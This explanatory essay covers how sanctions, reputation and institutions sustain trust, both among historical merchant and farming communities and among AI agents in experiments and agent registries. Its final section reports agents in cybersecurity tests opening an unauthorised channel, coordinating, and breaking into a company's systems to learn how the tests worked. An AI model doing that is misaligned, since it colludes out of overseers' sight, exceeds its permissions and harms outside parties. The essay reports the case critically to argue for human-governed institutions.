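*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) argues that sanctions among AI agents should be legitimate, proportional, reversible and understandable to the agents. It proposes tests of such institutions but reports no results. The evidence for these conditions, and for the need for sanctions to be accurate, comes from other work and varies in strength.

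**Legitimacy.** The clearest evidence that legitimacy matters is the contrast between fair and greedy demands in the trust game. A vote can also make a sanction more acceptable, which may partly explain why Tyran and Feld's mild penalty worked better when groups had chosen it. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006) reports that how much harm sanctions do depends on how much people already trust each other and the authority in charge. A group that distrusts its authority may therefore need to address that distrust before it adds penalties.

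**Accuracy.** A penalty deters only if violators are more likely to receive it than people who follow the rules. If e is the probability that a compliant member is penalised by mistake or out of spite, the deterrence condition becomes

(q − e) × F ≥ g.

A fine of 50 just offsets a gain of 10 from breaking the rule if violators have a 20% chance of being caught. If 10% of compliant members are fined too, the fine has to be 100. If both groups are equally likely to be fined, no fine is large enough. This helps explain why punishment did so little in cities where players punished contributors and free riders alike. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, checking reports made removals more accurate in at least 11 of the 12 combinations.

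Removing an agent after one rejected report was disproportionate because it treated an honest mistake like deliberate abuse, while growing penalties fell mainly on repeat offenders. But a group that rarely catches violators needs large fines to deter them, and large fines may seem unfair to those fined. A group that catches more violators can use smaller fines. Small penalties can also backfire, as the weak fine in the trust game and the day-care fine did.

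**A way back.** There is less evidence on whether violators need a way to regain their standing. In the version of the reliability score described above, an agent needs six accurate reports to regain its starting score after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. An agent removed for a violation can never return, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test what would happen if it could. To isolate the effect of a way back, an experimenter would have to keep the penalty the same and vary only whether violators could regain their standing.

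### Whether sanctions displace trust among AI agents

None of the experiments with AI agents described so far tested whether removing a sanction leaves agents less trusting than if they had never had one. Agents in the simulated market faced fines either throughout a run or not at all, and Ye and Steinhardt did not remove their reporting system.

A researcher could test this with Chen's escape game. Some agents would work together under a penalty for careless answers, and others would never have one. The researcher would then remove the penalty and compare how much each group spent on checking their teammates' work.

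The result is hard to predict. A language model could infer, as people seem to, that its teammates behaved well only because of the fine, since drawing that conclusion doesn't require feeling insulted. But an agent that keeps no record of the fine couldn't draw it. The effect may therefore depend on what agents write in their notes, as suspicion of a teammate seemed to in Chen's experiment.

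## How reputation sustains trust and when it fails

In Chen's escape game, an agent used its notes about a careless teammate only in its own later decisions. If such information reaches others who may deal with the teammate later, it becomes a reputation, which can work as a sanction without a warden or a fine. For example, if neighbours know that a household never pays its garden dues, they can stop lending it their tools.

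A good record can produce trust, because it is evidence of character, or assurance, because even a selfish person wants to protect it. Outsiders often can't tell whether character or self-interest keeps someone honest. The difference matters when a deal will leave no trace, because cheating then won't damage the person's record.

### Helping strangers

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone and later receiving help from somebody else who knows about it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which random pairs meet, usually only once. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. A donor's score rises by one for helping and falls by one for refusing. Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation can last only if the probability q of knowing the other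 player's score satisfies

q > c / b.

In a simplified case, donors refuse players they know to be unhelpful and help everyone else. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a helpful player earns b − c. A player who never helps loses nothing and still receives b whenever the donor doesn't know their record, for an average of (1 − q)b. Helping therefore earns more if qb is greater than c.

If helping takes 2 points from the donor and gives the recipient 10, reputation sustains helping only when donors know more than 20% of other players' records. When donors know half the records, a helpful player earns 8 points and an unhelpful one earns 5, but when they know only a tenth, the unhelpful player earns 9 and does better than the helpful one. If helping takes 8 points from the donor, donors have to know more than 80% of records. Reputation therefore sustains helping more easily when the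 donor gives up less.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated 100 players who each took part in an average of 2.5 encounters per generation. Players who earned more left more offspring with the same strategy. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone whose score was zero or higher.

Cooperation did not last when offspring occasionally adopted a new strategy at random. Players who helped everyone, including known defectors, gradually displaced players who helped selectively, just as second-order free riders displace punishers. Defectors could then spread.

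### Justified and unjustified refusals

Under this scoring system, a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as a cheat would. This damages the player's reputation, even though the group needs players to refuse cheats.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reviews rules that avoid this problem by also taking into account the standing of the person refused. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined rules for judging a donor by the donor's action, the recipient's standing and the donor's own standing. Only eight of these rules produced cooperation that no other strategy could displace. All eight distinguish a justified refusal, where the recipient has a bad record, from an unjustified one.

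Applying these rules requires much more information. To judge whether Anna was right to refuse Ben, a neighbour has to know Ben's record. If Ben once refused Carla, the neighbour also has to know whether Carla deserved it, and so on.

People may also disagree about someone's reputation. If Ann thinks well of Ben and Carl doesn't, Ann will see Carl's refusal to help Ben as an offence. She may then refuse to help Carl, which looks like an offence to anyone who shares Carl's opinion of Ben. Mistakes about who did what can therefore undermine cooperation when everyone keeps their own private record of others' reputations. Gossip can bring opinions into line, but it can also spread false rumours.

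Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, argue that simple scores don't give people robust incentives and that systems based on standing are too sensitive to what people know. They propose instead a record based on a person's own past behaviour.

### Cooperation without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proved that a community can sustain cooperation even if members know only their own experience. The simplest way is for everyone to cooperate until someone cheats them, and then to cheat everyone they meet. The number of cheaters can at most double each round, so in a community of 128 people, one cheater could end all cooperation in as few as seven rounds. A selfish member who foresees this has a reason not to cheat.

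Here the spread of distrust is the punishment for cheating. This punishment is crude because it falls mostly on innocent people and reaches the original cheat only after many rounds. A single honest mistake can also start it. The result is better evidence that cooperation without records is possible than that real communities could rely on it.

Kandori's second, more practical result is that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits everyone if its members carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically. A label summarises a long history so that a stranger can check it quickly. But someone has to update it correctly, so the problem of judging refusals remains.

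### Ratings on eBay

People respond to reputation. In the laboratory experiments that Nowak and Sigmund review, many players gave money to strangers who could never repay them, and the recipient's record considerably influenced whether they gave. Merchants without courts and sellers on illegal online markets have also relied on reputation, and eBay let researchers measure its value.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, worked with an established seller of vintage postcards, who offered matched batches of cards under either the usual name or new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for cards sold under the usual name. This is fairly direct evidence of trust, because buyers paid before they received the cards, though it comes from a single seller.

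In a second comparison, one or two negative ratings did not reduce what buyers would pay a new seller. Perhaps buyers already expected so little of newcomers that the negative ratings made no difference. If so, reputation restrains established sellers much more than new ones.

Ratings are useful only if people give them honestly. On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other, and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating before responding. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, found that this led to retaliation, which gave buyers a reason not to complain. Suppose a seller cheats 20 of 100 buyers, but 15 of those 20 leave no rating because they fear retaliation. The record then shows 80 good ratings and 5 bad ones, or 94% positive. A buyer who needs a 90% chance of honest treatment would wrongly decide to buy.

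Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies in the laboratory. One kept ratings hidden until both sides had submitted theirs, and the other added a rating that only buyers could give. The changes made ratings more accurate and increased trust and the gains from trade. Retaliatory ratings were a way of abusing enforcement, like the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, and better rules reduced the damage in both cases.

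### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Reputation worked poorly for language models in the most direct comparison so far. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a study presented at ICML, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

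- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Three players decide whether to contribute.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds, at the same time.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, but the player who named it receives a $2 bonus and the other loses $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.

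Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repeated play.** Players kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw what their new partners had done in the last three. A fuller version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
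- **Mediators.** Players could let a third party decide for them, according to a plan that everyone knew in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree to pay each other depending on what they did.

For mediators and contracts, each player first proposed a design, and the group then voted on the proposals. In theory, all four mechanisms allow even selfish players to cooperate fully.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows what happened when models that earned more became more common over 1,000 simulated steps.

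| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own actions only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why they can be effective. If the players agree that a lone defector pays the other player 2, the defector ends with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. This sanction meets the deterrence condition, and the violator is certain to pay it.

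A mediator can remove the risk of being exploited. It might cooperate for both players if both let it decide for them, and defect for a player if only that player does. A player who uses it never does worse than they would by defecting.

Both mechanisms provide assurance, but reputation is harder to understand because a player has to interpret a history, predict what the partner will do next and consider how future partners will view the response. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives this difference as one possible explanation for the results.

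### Why good records earned so little

Indirect reciprocity works only if players treat partners with good records better. In CoopEval, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They did punish bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

Partners without a history appeared only in the first round, so part of this difference may reflect a general loss of cooperation over time. But the payoffs also suggest that models gained little from a good record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut its partners in the first round at least half the time. Yet the Gemini models, which did well under the other mechanisms, had the lowest average payoffs under both versions of reputation. Qwen3-30B, usually one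 of the weaker models, had the highest. The margins of error are wide, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Early defection also made the histories harder to interpret. Once many players had defected, a record full of defections could belong to a cheat or to someone who refused to cooperate with cheats. The models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms.

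The fuller version did slightly worse, even though it contained the information needed to identify a justified refusal. The difference could easily be due to chance, but shorter histories also went with more cooperation in a further test using the prisoner's dilemma. The models may have struggled to use a long record, just as people often judge others by simple rules.

Nobody had given the models a shared rule for judging records. Tewolde notes that players could propose and vote on mediators and contracts, but had no way to agree on what counted as a good reputation. This difference is significant because voting raised cooperation among people in Tyran and Feld's experiment. A version that let agents choose a rule for judging refusals might do considerably better.

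### What selection changed

Without any mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed the little there was. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and the others exploited it until it disappeared. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, selection favoured models that could sustain cooperation.

Selection changed only how common each model was, and no model learned anything. With mediators, for example, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 while four of the other models averaged at least 0.76, so cooperation rose as GPT-4o became rarer. People who choose agents by how much the agents earn could have a similar effect on a real market.

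Tewolde and colleagues could not run this test for reputation because players kept changing partners, so the payoffs did not belong to fixed match-ups. It is unknown whether selection would help under reputation, and it could make matters worse if helpful agents really do earn less than unhelpful ones.

The results cover one or two designs of each mechanism, and newer models may handle records better. *CoopEval* also measured payoffs rather than trust. Still, it is good evidence that publishing agents' past behaviour is not enough to make them cooperate.

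### Names that cost nothing to replace

People on the internet can often discard a bad record, which the players in *CoopEval* could not do. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when anyone can return under a new name. Other members can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names. If they treat newcomers well, cheats face no penalty.

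Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a good record. They proved that, in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement supports much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly under this arrangement because other people can change their names. An entry fee would let the group welcome newcomers, but it would exclude people who can't afford it. Another option is to give everyone one free name that they can't replace.

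*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this problem to AI agents that handle other people's money. A better reputation attracts more business, which gives an agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a month and keeps a 5% fee, or $50. It could instead steal $800 and pay $20 for a new identity. Stealing leaves it $730 ahead of an honest agent that month. It then loses $50 in fees for each month it spends rebuilding its business. Ignoring interest and other costs, theft is profitable unless rebuilding takes at least 15 months.

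Now suppose the agent must deposit $400, which it loses if it cheats. Cheating then leaves it only $330 ahead, so a seven-month delay is enough to deter it. But the deposit ties up money that honest agents could use elsewhere, and in the model this can reduce the quality of their work. Gatta and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not measure how often agents abandon an identity.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents could issue their own identities and use reputation instead of money as collateral, so that an agent that defaulted would damage its reputation. But this collateral is worth little if an agent can quickly start again under a new identity.

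### Agents that change behind the same name

A lasting name does not solve the problem if the agent behind it changes. An owner can replace the underlying model but keep the name, or make many copies that all claim the same history. The models in the simulated market responded very differently to the same ban on collusion, so one model's record may be a poor guide to how its replacement will behave.

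*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes rules for what must stay the same when an agent moves to a new model or server and for who may authorise a successor, partly to prevent two copies from both acting as the sole original. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents remember, follow and protect an explicit description of their identity through authorised changes.

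These proposals would help people work out which agent they are dealing with, but not whether it is as honest after a change as it was before. To help with that, a rating system could record which model the agent was using when each review was written, and give less weight to reviews from before a change.

### The largest open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. One registry lists agents and another stores reviews of them. Anyone can register an agent without proving who they are, and owners can transfer an agent's identity to somebody else. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the number of registered identities had passed 550,000 by October.

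Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all registrations and reviews on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
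| Rated agents with only flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered identities were placeholders. At least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task, so most were of little use. The registry prevents owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this with Sybils, which are accounts that one person creates to pose as many people.

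A few fake reviews can completely change an agent's score, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and its built-in summary is a simple average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Even if users ignored ratings outside 0 to 100, one perfect review would lift the typical agent above 90.

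Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when the money in their accounts could be traced to the same original source. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, because a platform might fund accounts for many independent users. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents and gave them similar scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent judgement.

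If the flagged reviews are worthless, a buyer who picks a rated agent on Base at random has about a 13% chance of finding any genuine review. Applied loosely, Nowak and Sigmund's condition would then allow cooperation only where its cost is below 13% of the benefit. Honest agents also lose, because buyers have little reason to believe their good scores.

Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether buyers trusted the scores or lost money because of them. The payments they could trace on Base were small, with a median of $0.70 per agent, which may partly explain why few people left genuine reviews. Agents rarely voted on each other's comments on Moltbook, so they may not leave reviews either unless instructed to.

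### Limiting what fake identities can gain

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry link each review to a verified payment, limit the influence of each reviewer, and replace the average with a measure that extreme ratings can't distort. These changes would make manipulation more expensive. However, an owner could still pay their own agent from a second account and then review it, losing little more than the transaction fees.

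Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit losses even when fake identities go undetected. Each agent has limits on how much it trusts particular other agents, and a payment can go through only along a chain of agents with enough unused trust. Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest one up to $10. The dishonest agent can create thousands of fake partners to vouch for it, but honest agents still can't have more than $20 at risk through those two links.

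A payment takes up part of the limit until the buyer reports on the result. Good or neutral feedback frees that amount for later payments, while bad feedback removes it permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving an ordinary payment cost about $0.04–0.21, which is reasonable for a $50 job but too much for a payment of a few cents.

The tests used a prototype and a network based on past Ethereum transactions, so they don't show how well the system would work in a real market. The system also needs a set of agents that everyone accepts as honest from the start, so somebody still has to decide whom the market trusts first. A new seller has to pay one of these agents for its first link, which is a version of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee.

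## Communities that kept trust without a state

Merchants and farmers have often had to deal with people whom no state could or would punish for cheating. Some of their communities kept trading or sharing resources for generations. If these communities did so without any enforcement, they would be strong evidence against the claim that unenforced norms erode trust.

To understand how a community kept trust without a state, we need to know who noticed violations, who judged them, what violators lost and whether a standing body was involved. Historical records mostly show what people were willing to risk, such as goods sent abroad with an agent, and rarely measure trust itself. Willingness to take such risks usually reflects both trust and assurance.

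### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. Historians call them the Maghribi traders. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could lie about the sale price. Merchants often exchanged services instead of paying for them. Harvard Law School's *HLS Private Law Workshop; Lisa Bernstein, Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (Again)* (2017) gives the example of an agent who sells a merchant's flax abroad and receives introductions to important merchants in return.

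Many of the Maghribi traders' letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, stored old papers that might mention God. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) uses these letters to argue that a coalition kept agents honest. An agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the others too. Members learned about misconduct from each other's letters. About 15% of the letters' content concerned other traders' behaviour.

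A trader named Abun ben Sadaqa was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that nobody had ever been so widely repudiated, and that a former associate was ashamed to receive letters from him. He later cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network, according to the historian Jessica Goldberg. In another case, a merchant in Egypt accused a Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed the agent money withheld it.

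Shunning a cheat can be in a merchant's own interest. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 100. An agent in good standing would lose future business worth 150 by stealing, and so stays honest. An agent whom most merchants already avoid might have only 40 to lose, and would therefore steal. A merchant who refuses to hire that agent avoids a loss and helps to enforce the norm, so the coalition doesn't depend on people who punish at their own expense. But this works only if merchants expect each other to shun cheats. If everyone else would still hire the agent, he would still have 150 to lose and be fairly safe to hire.

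In *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argue that no document shows such a coalition existed. They think the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents and also relied on a loose network of trusted associates, much as European merchants did.

Greif replied that the sources his critics cite contain at most four legal disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents. In one collection of 745 documents, no more than six are court papers from trade disputes. The Jewish courts also had little power to force anyone to appear or pay. One trader waited about ten years after forming a partnership before turning to a court in 1085, although the partner had never sent accounts or money.

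A court that deters cheating well is rarely used, so the small number of lawsuits doesn't show that reputation, rather than courts, kept agents honest. Greif accepts this point. The choice of agents is better evidence that reputation mattered. Only about 2% of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslim, although Jews and Muslims cooperated in many other ways. Outsiders had less to lose from a bad name among the Maghribis, so they were riskier to hire. However, this pattern fits a loose network of associates about as well as it fits a coalition.

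Both sides accept that the traders had reputations to protect and courts to turn to, but disagree about how much each mattered. Traders could also combine the two. The merchant who accused the Tunisian agent appealed to a court several times, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what the agent had done.

Reputation could work over long distances among the Maghribi traders even if most of them did not know each other. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of their letters and describes close local groups connected by a smaller number of long-distance ties. Suppose 300 traders live in ten towns, with 30 in each. They would need 44,850 links for every trader to exchange news directly with every other, but news could reach everyone through 4,395 links if all the traders within each town knew each other and one link connected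 each pair of towns. Bernstein concludes that such a network might have supported the Maghribis' trade with little or no use of public courts.

### A judge who can only keep records

In a larger market, merchants may have no letters about a stranger. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a private judge without any power of force could solve this problem. Their inspiration was the medieval fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. In the model, two merchants never meet more than once, and neither can find out about the other's past without the judge. Each trade goes as follows:

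1. Each merchant can pay the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. They trade, and each decides whether to be honest.
3. A cheated merchant can pay to bring a complaint, but only after having checked the other merchant in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the debt, and merchants who check the record will not trade honestly with the cheat again.

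Suppose an honest trade earns each merchant 10, while cheating an honest partner earns 30. Checking the record costs 2, and bringing a complaint costs 5. After each trade, a merchant has an 80% chance of trading again, or four more trades on average. Each of these is worth 8 after the checking fee, so a clean record is worth 32.

The damages have to be at least 20, or cheating would still be profitable. They also have to be above 5, or victims wouldn't complain. But they can't exceed 32, because the cheat would then rather lose the clean record than pay, and a victim who foresaw this wouldn't complain. Damages of 25 satisfy all three conditions.

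If the chance of trading again is only 60%, a merchant can expect 1.5 more trades, and a clean record is worth 12. Any damages large enough to deter cheating are then more than a cheat would voluntarily pay. The judge can therefore deter cheating only if future trade is worth enough to the merchants.

Only merchants who have checked may complain, so a merchant who doesn't check has no protection and becomes an easy target. Without this rule, each merchant could save the fee and leave others to boycott cheats.

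When the system works, everyone checks and nobody cheats, so the judge has no cases to hear.

The judge might also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest merchant and threatens to report a false debt. Merchants who believe that paying once would invite further demands can protect themselves by refusing, because the judge then loses a fee and gains nothing. Stopping a judge from hiding a real debt is harder, because the judge and the cheat can share the profit from the next fraud, and Milgrom and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

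The model shows that such a system is possible, but it describes the actual fairs poorly. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public authorities enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne had appointed fair-wardens by the 1170s. The wardens were running a court at each fair by the 1220s at the latest, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods and fine or imprison people. Merchants could also use town and church courts.

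Even so, exclusion was useful where the count's officials couldn't reach. When people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. The model relies on the same penalty, but here a public authority threatened it, and against all of a city's merchants instead of the culprits.

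### Cattle, pastures and water

Some communities prefer their own norms even when they could go to court. In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land. The owner's legal liability depended on whether the land was in an "open" or a "closed" range, and many residents misunderstood the difference. In both areas, they mostly followed the norm that owners should control their animals and make up for any damage.

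A rancher who found a stray would usually phone the owner and perhaps look after the animal for a few days. Neighbours put up with small losses because they expected favours to even out over the years. If an owner was repeatedly careless, they complained and gossiped, then threatened to harm the cattle and occasionally did. They rarely sued, and no standing body judged ordinary disputes, but the ranchers knew each other well enough to impose these sanctions themselves.

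Gossip had little effect on one large rancher whose cattle kept straying. The neighbours eventually persuaded the county to change the legal status of the range. Informal sanctions worked on people who cared what their neighbours thought, but the residents needed an authority to deal with someone who did not.

Communities that share a resource have often appointed their own officials. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for a century or more, in some cases for several:

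- **Törbel, Switzerland.** Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed in winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine.
- **Valencia, Spain.** Farmers took turns to draw water from canals. Someone waiting for a turn had a good reason to watch the person before them, and a weekly court of farmers' representatives settled disputes.
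- **Villages in Japan.** Guards patrolled the common forests and meadows, and could demand cash and sake from people they caught breaking the rules.

The first two arrangements reduce second-order free riding because the people who watch for violations gain by doing so. The Swiss official earned money, and the waiting farmer protected his own turn.

Penalties in these communities, which Ostrom called graduated sanctions, usually started small and grew if someone broke the rules again or did serious harm. Suppose a farmer gains 10 by taking extra water and has a 50% chance of being caught. A first fine of 5 costs the farmer 2.5 on average, too little to deter the violation. If the next fine is 40, it costs 20 on average, more than the farmer gains from a second violation. A farmer in an emergency can therefore break the rule once without being ruined, but would lose money on average by continuing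 to break it.

Even a small fine shows the farmer that someone is watching and reassures others that violators get noticed. Without the threat of a larger fine, farmers might have treated the small one as a price for extra water, as parents seem to have treated the day-care fine as a price for lateness.

Ostrom also examined shared resources that users had failed to manage, and these lacked several features of the successful ones. This is reasonable evidence that the features help, but they tended to occur together, so the comparison cannot show how much graduated sanctions contributed by themselves. The state also had some role, since one of the features was that governments let users make and enforce their own rules.

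### Diamonds, cotton and illegal drugs

Richman explains in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* that courts are of little help to diamond dealers because diamonds are easy to carry, valuable everywhere and almost impossible to trace. A dealer who buys on credit can disappear with the stones.

In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), Bernstein described how diamond dealers in New York handled this risk. Many belonged to a club whose members agreed to take disputes to its arbitrators. The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid promptly. Otherwise, it informed its members and foreign diamond exchanges, which could end the dealer's career. The arbitrators worked much like the private judge in the model, although a New York court could enforce their awards.

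Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that diamond merchants have lost trust in one another and confidence in the industry's arbitration. In *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation*, Richman describes several pressures on the trade. Low-wage workers in India displaced better-paid Western merchants, and the mining company De Beers began selling directly to consumers.

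The private judge model suggests one way such changes could undermine arbitration. A dealer who expects less future business has less reason to protect it by paying a judgment, so arbitrators could lose much of their power even if they followed the same rules. This is an inference from the model, and other causes may have mattered more.

Private arbitration has lasted longer in the American cotton trade. Bernstein (2013) found that merchants usually comply promptly with the industry's tribunals, which have worked well since the mid-1800s despite great social change and extreme price swings. The tribunals explain their decisions in written opinions, and most people in the market know the rules. Clear public rules may have helped the cotton system last, but two industries are too few to show this.

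Sellers of illegal drugs have no legal protection. On Silk Road, an online market that the FBI closed in 2013, buyers paid strangers who used false names and rated them afterwards. *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) shows that the site's better-rated sellers could charge higher prices and sold more.

Such a premium gives sellers a reason to be honest. Suppose a good record lets a seller charge $4 more on each of 200 future sales. The record is worth $800, which is more than the seller would gain by keeping a $100 payment without sending the drugs. As on eBay, the premium also shows how much more buyers would pay for a seller they considered reliable.

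Besides ratings, Silk Road protected buyers by usually holding their money until the drugs arrived and having its staff settle disputes. Buyers therefore had to trust the site instead of the seller, which could be a mistake. In 2015, the operators of a later market, Evolution, disappeared with about $12 million they were holding for users.

### No state, but still enforcement

The table compares the communities.

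| Community | Who noticed violations | Who judged them | What violators could lose | Standing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | Merchants, partly through letters | Other merchants, sometimes a court | Future business and money owed to them | Courts with limited power |
| Champagne fairs | Trading partners and officials | Public courts | Goods, money, freedom or access to the fairs | Courts and fair-wardens |
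| Shasta County ranchers | Neighbours | Neighbours | Goodwill, and at worst their cattle | None for ordinary disputes |
| Shared pastures and water | Other users and guards | The users' own officials | Small fines, then larger ones | Local officials or courts |
| Diamond dealers | Trading partners | Arbitrators | Money, then their place in the trade | The dealers' club |
| Silk Road sellers | Buyers | Buyers and the site's staff | Sales and higher prices | The site |

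In all of these communities, people who broke norms had something to lose. Most of the communities managed with little help from a state, or would have been refused it if they had asked, but none shows that trust lasts when violations have no consequences.

But the cases can't prove that enforcement is necessary. Researchers chose most of them because cooperation had survived there and left records. A community where everybody was honest without any threat would have left few disputes to study. The experiments that added and removed penalties are better evidence about cause and effect.

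The ranchers came closest to having no institution. They were few, lived near each other for years and depended on each other in many ways. Larger or more scattered groups generally had someone whose job was to keep records, settle disputes or impose fines.

### Who decides what counts as a violation

Hadfield and Weingast (2012) argue in *What Is Law?* that even a group whose members do all the punishing needs a common authority to say what is punishable. In their model, two buyers can punish a seller by refusing to trade, but a boycott by only one of them is too weak to deter a violation.

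Suppose the seller saves 10 by delivering late and loses 6 for each buyer who stays away. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 12, which is more than the late delivery saved. If only one does, the seller comes out 4 ahead. Buyers who boycott also give up useful trade, so each wants to join only if the other will. If one buyer considers a two-day delay a violation and the other considers it normal, they cannot rely on each other to boycott.

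A public authority can solve this problem without punishing anyone, by declaring that deliveries more than a day late are violations. Each buyer only has to know that the other has heard the declaration and is likely to act on it. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this works only if the authority's rules are clear, stable and general, and the authority applies them impartially. Otherwise some buyers would expect its decisions to go against them and would have little reason to support it.

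Several of the communities fit this argument. The cotton tribunals published their reasoning, and the diamond dealers all agreed to the same arbitrators. Greif accepts that courts helped the Maghribi traders define what counted as misconduct. People shunned Abun, however, before an accepted authority had decided his case. The accusation spread through letters and rumours, and much of the damage remained after he cleared his name.

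The ranchers are an exception if "authority" means a particular body. They agreed that owners were responsible for their cattle, although nobody had officially declared it and the written law sometimes differed. A shared understanding can therefore be enough in a small, settled group. The argument for an authority is more convincing for groups whose members have different backgrounds and face new situations, where custom gives no clear answer.

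Online ratings require less agreement than a boycott, because a buyer who sees many complaints about a seller will go elsewhere even if nobody else does. But buyers still need to know roughly what the ratings mean. If some buyers give a bad rating for slow delivery and others only for fraud, an average combines the two and may penalise a slow but honest seller as harshly as a cheat.

### Lessons for AI agents

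AI agents can develop shared practices without any official institution. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed conventions. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

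A group of AI agents may cooperate well and still harm outsiders, just as ratings on Silk Road made it safer to buy illegal drugs. Törnberg argues that institutions for AI agents should do more than promote cooperation. People should decide which goals and risks are acceptable, and they should be able to challenge any authority that governs the agents.

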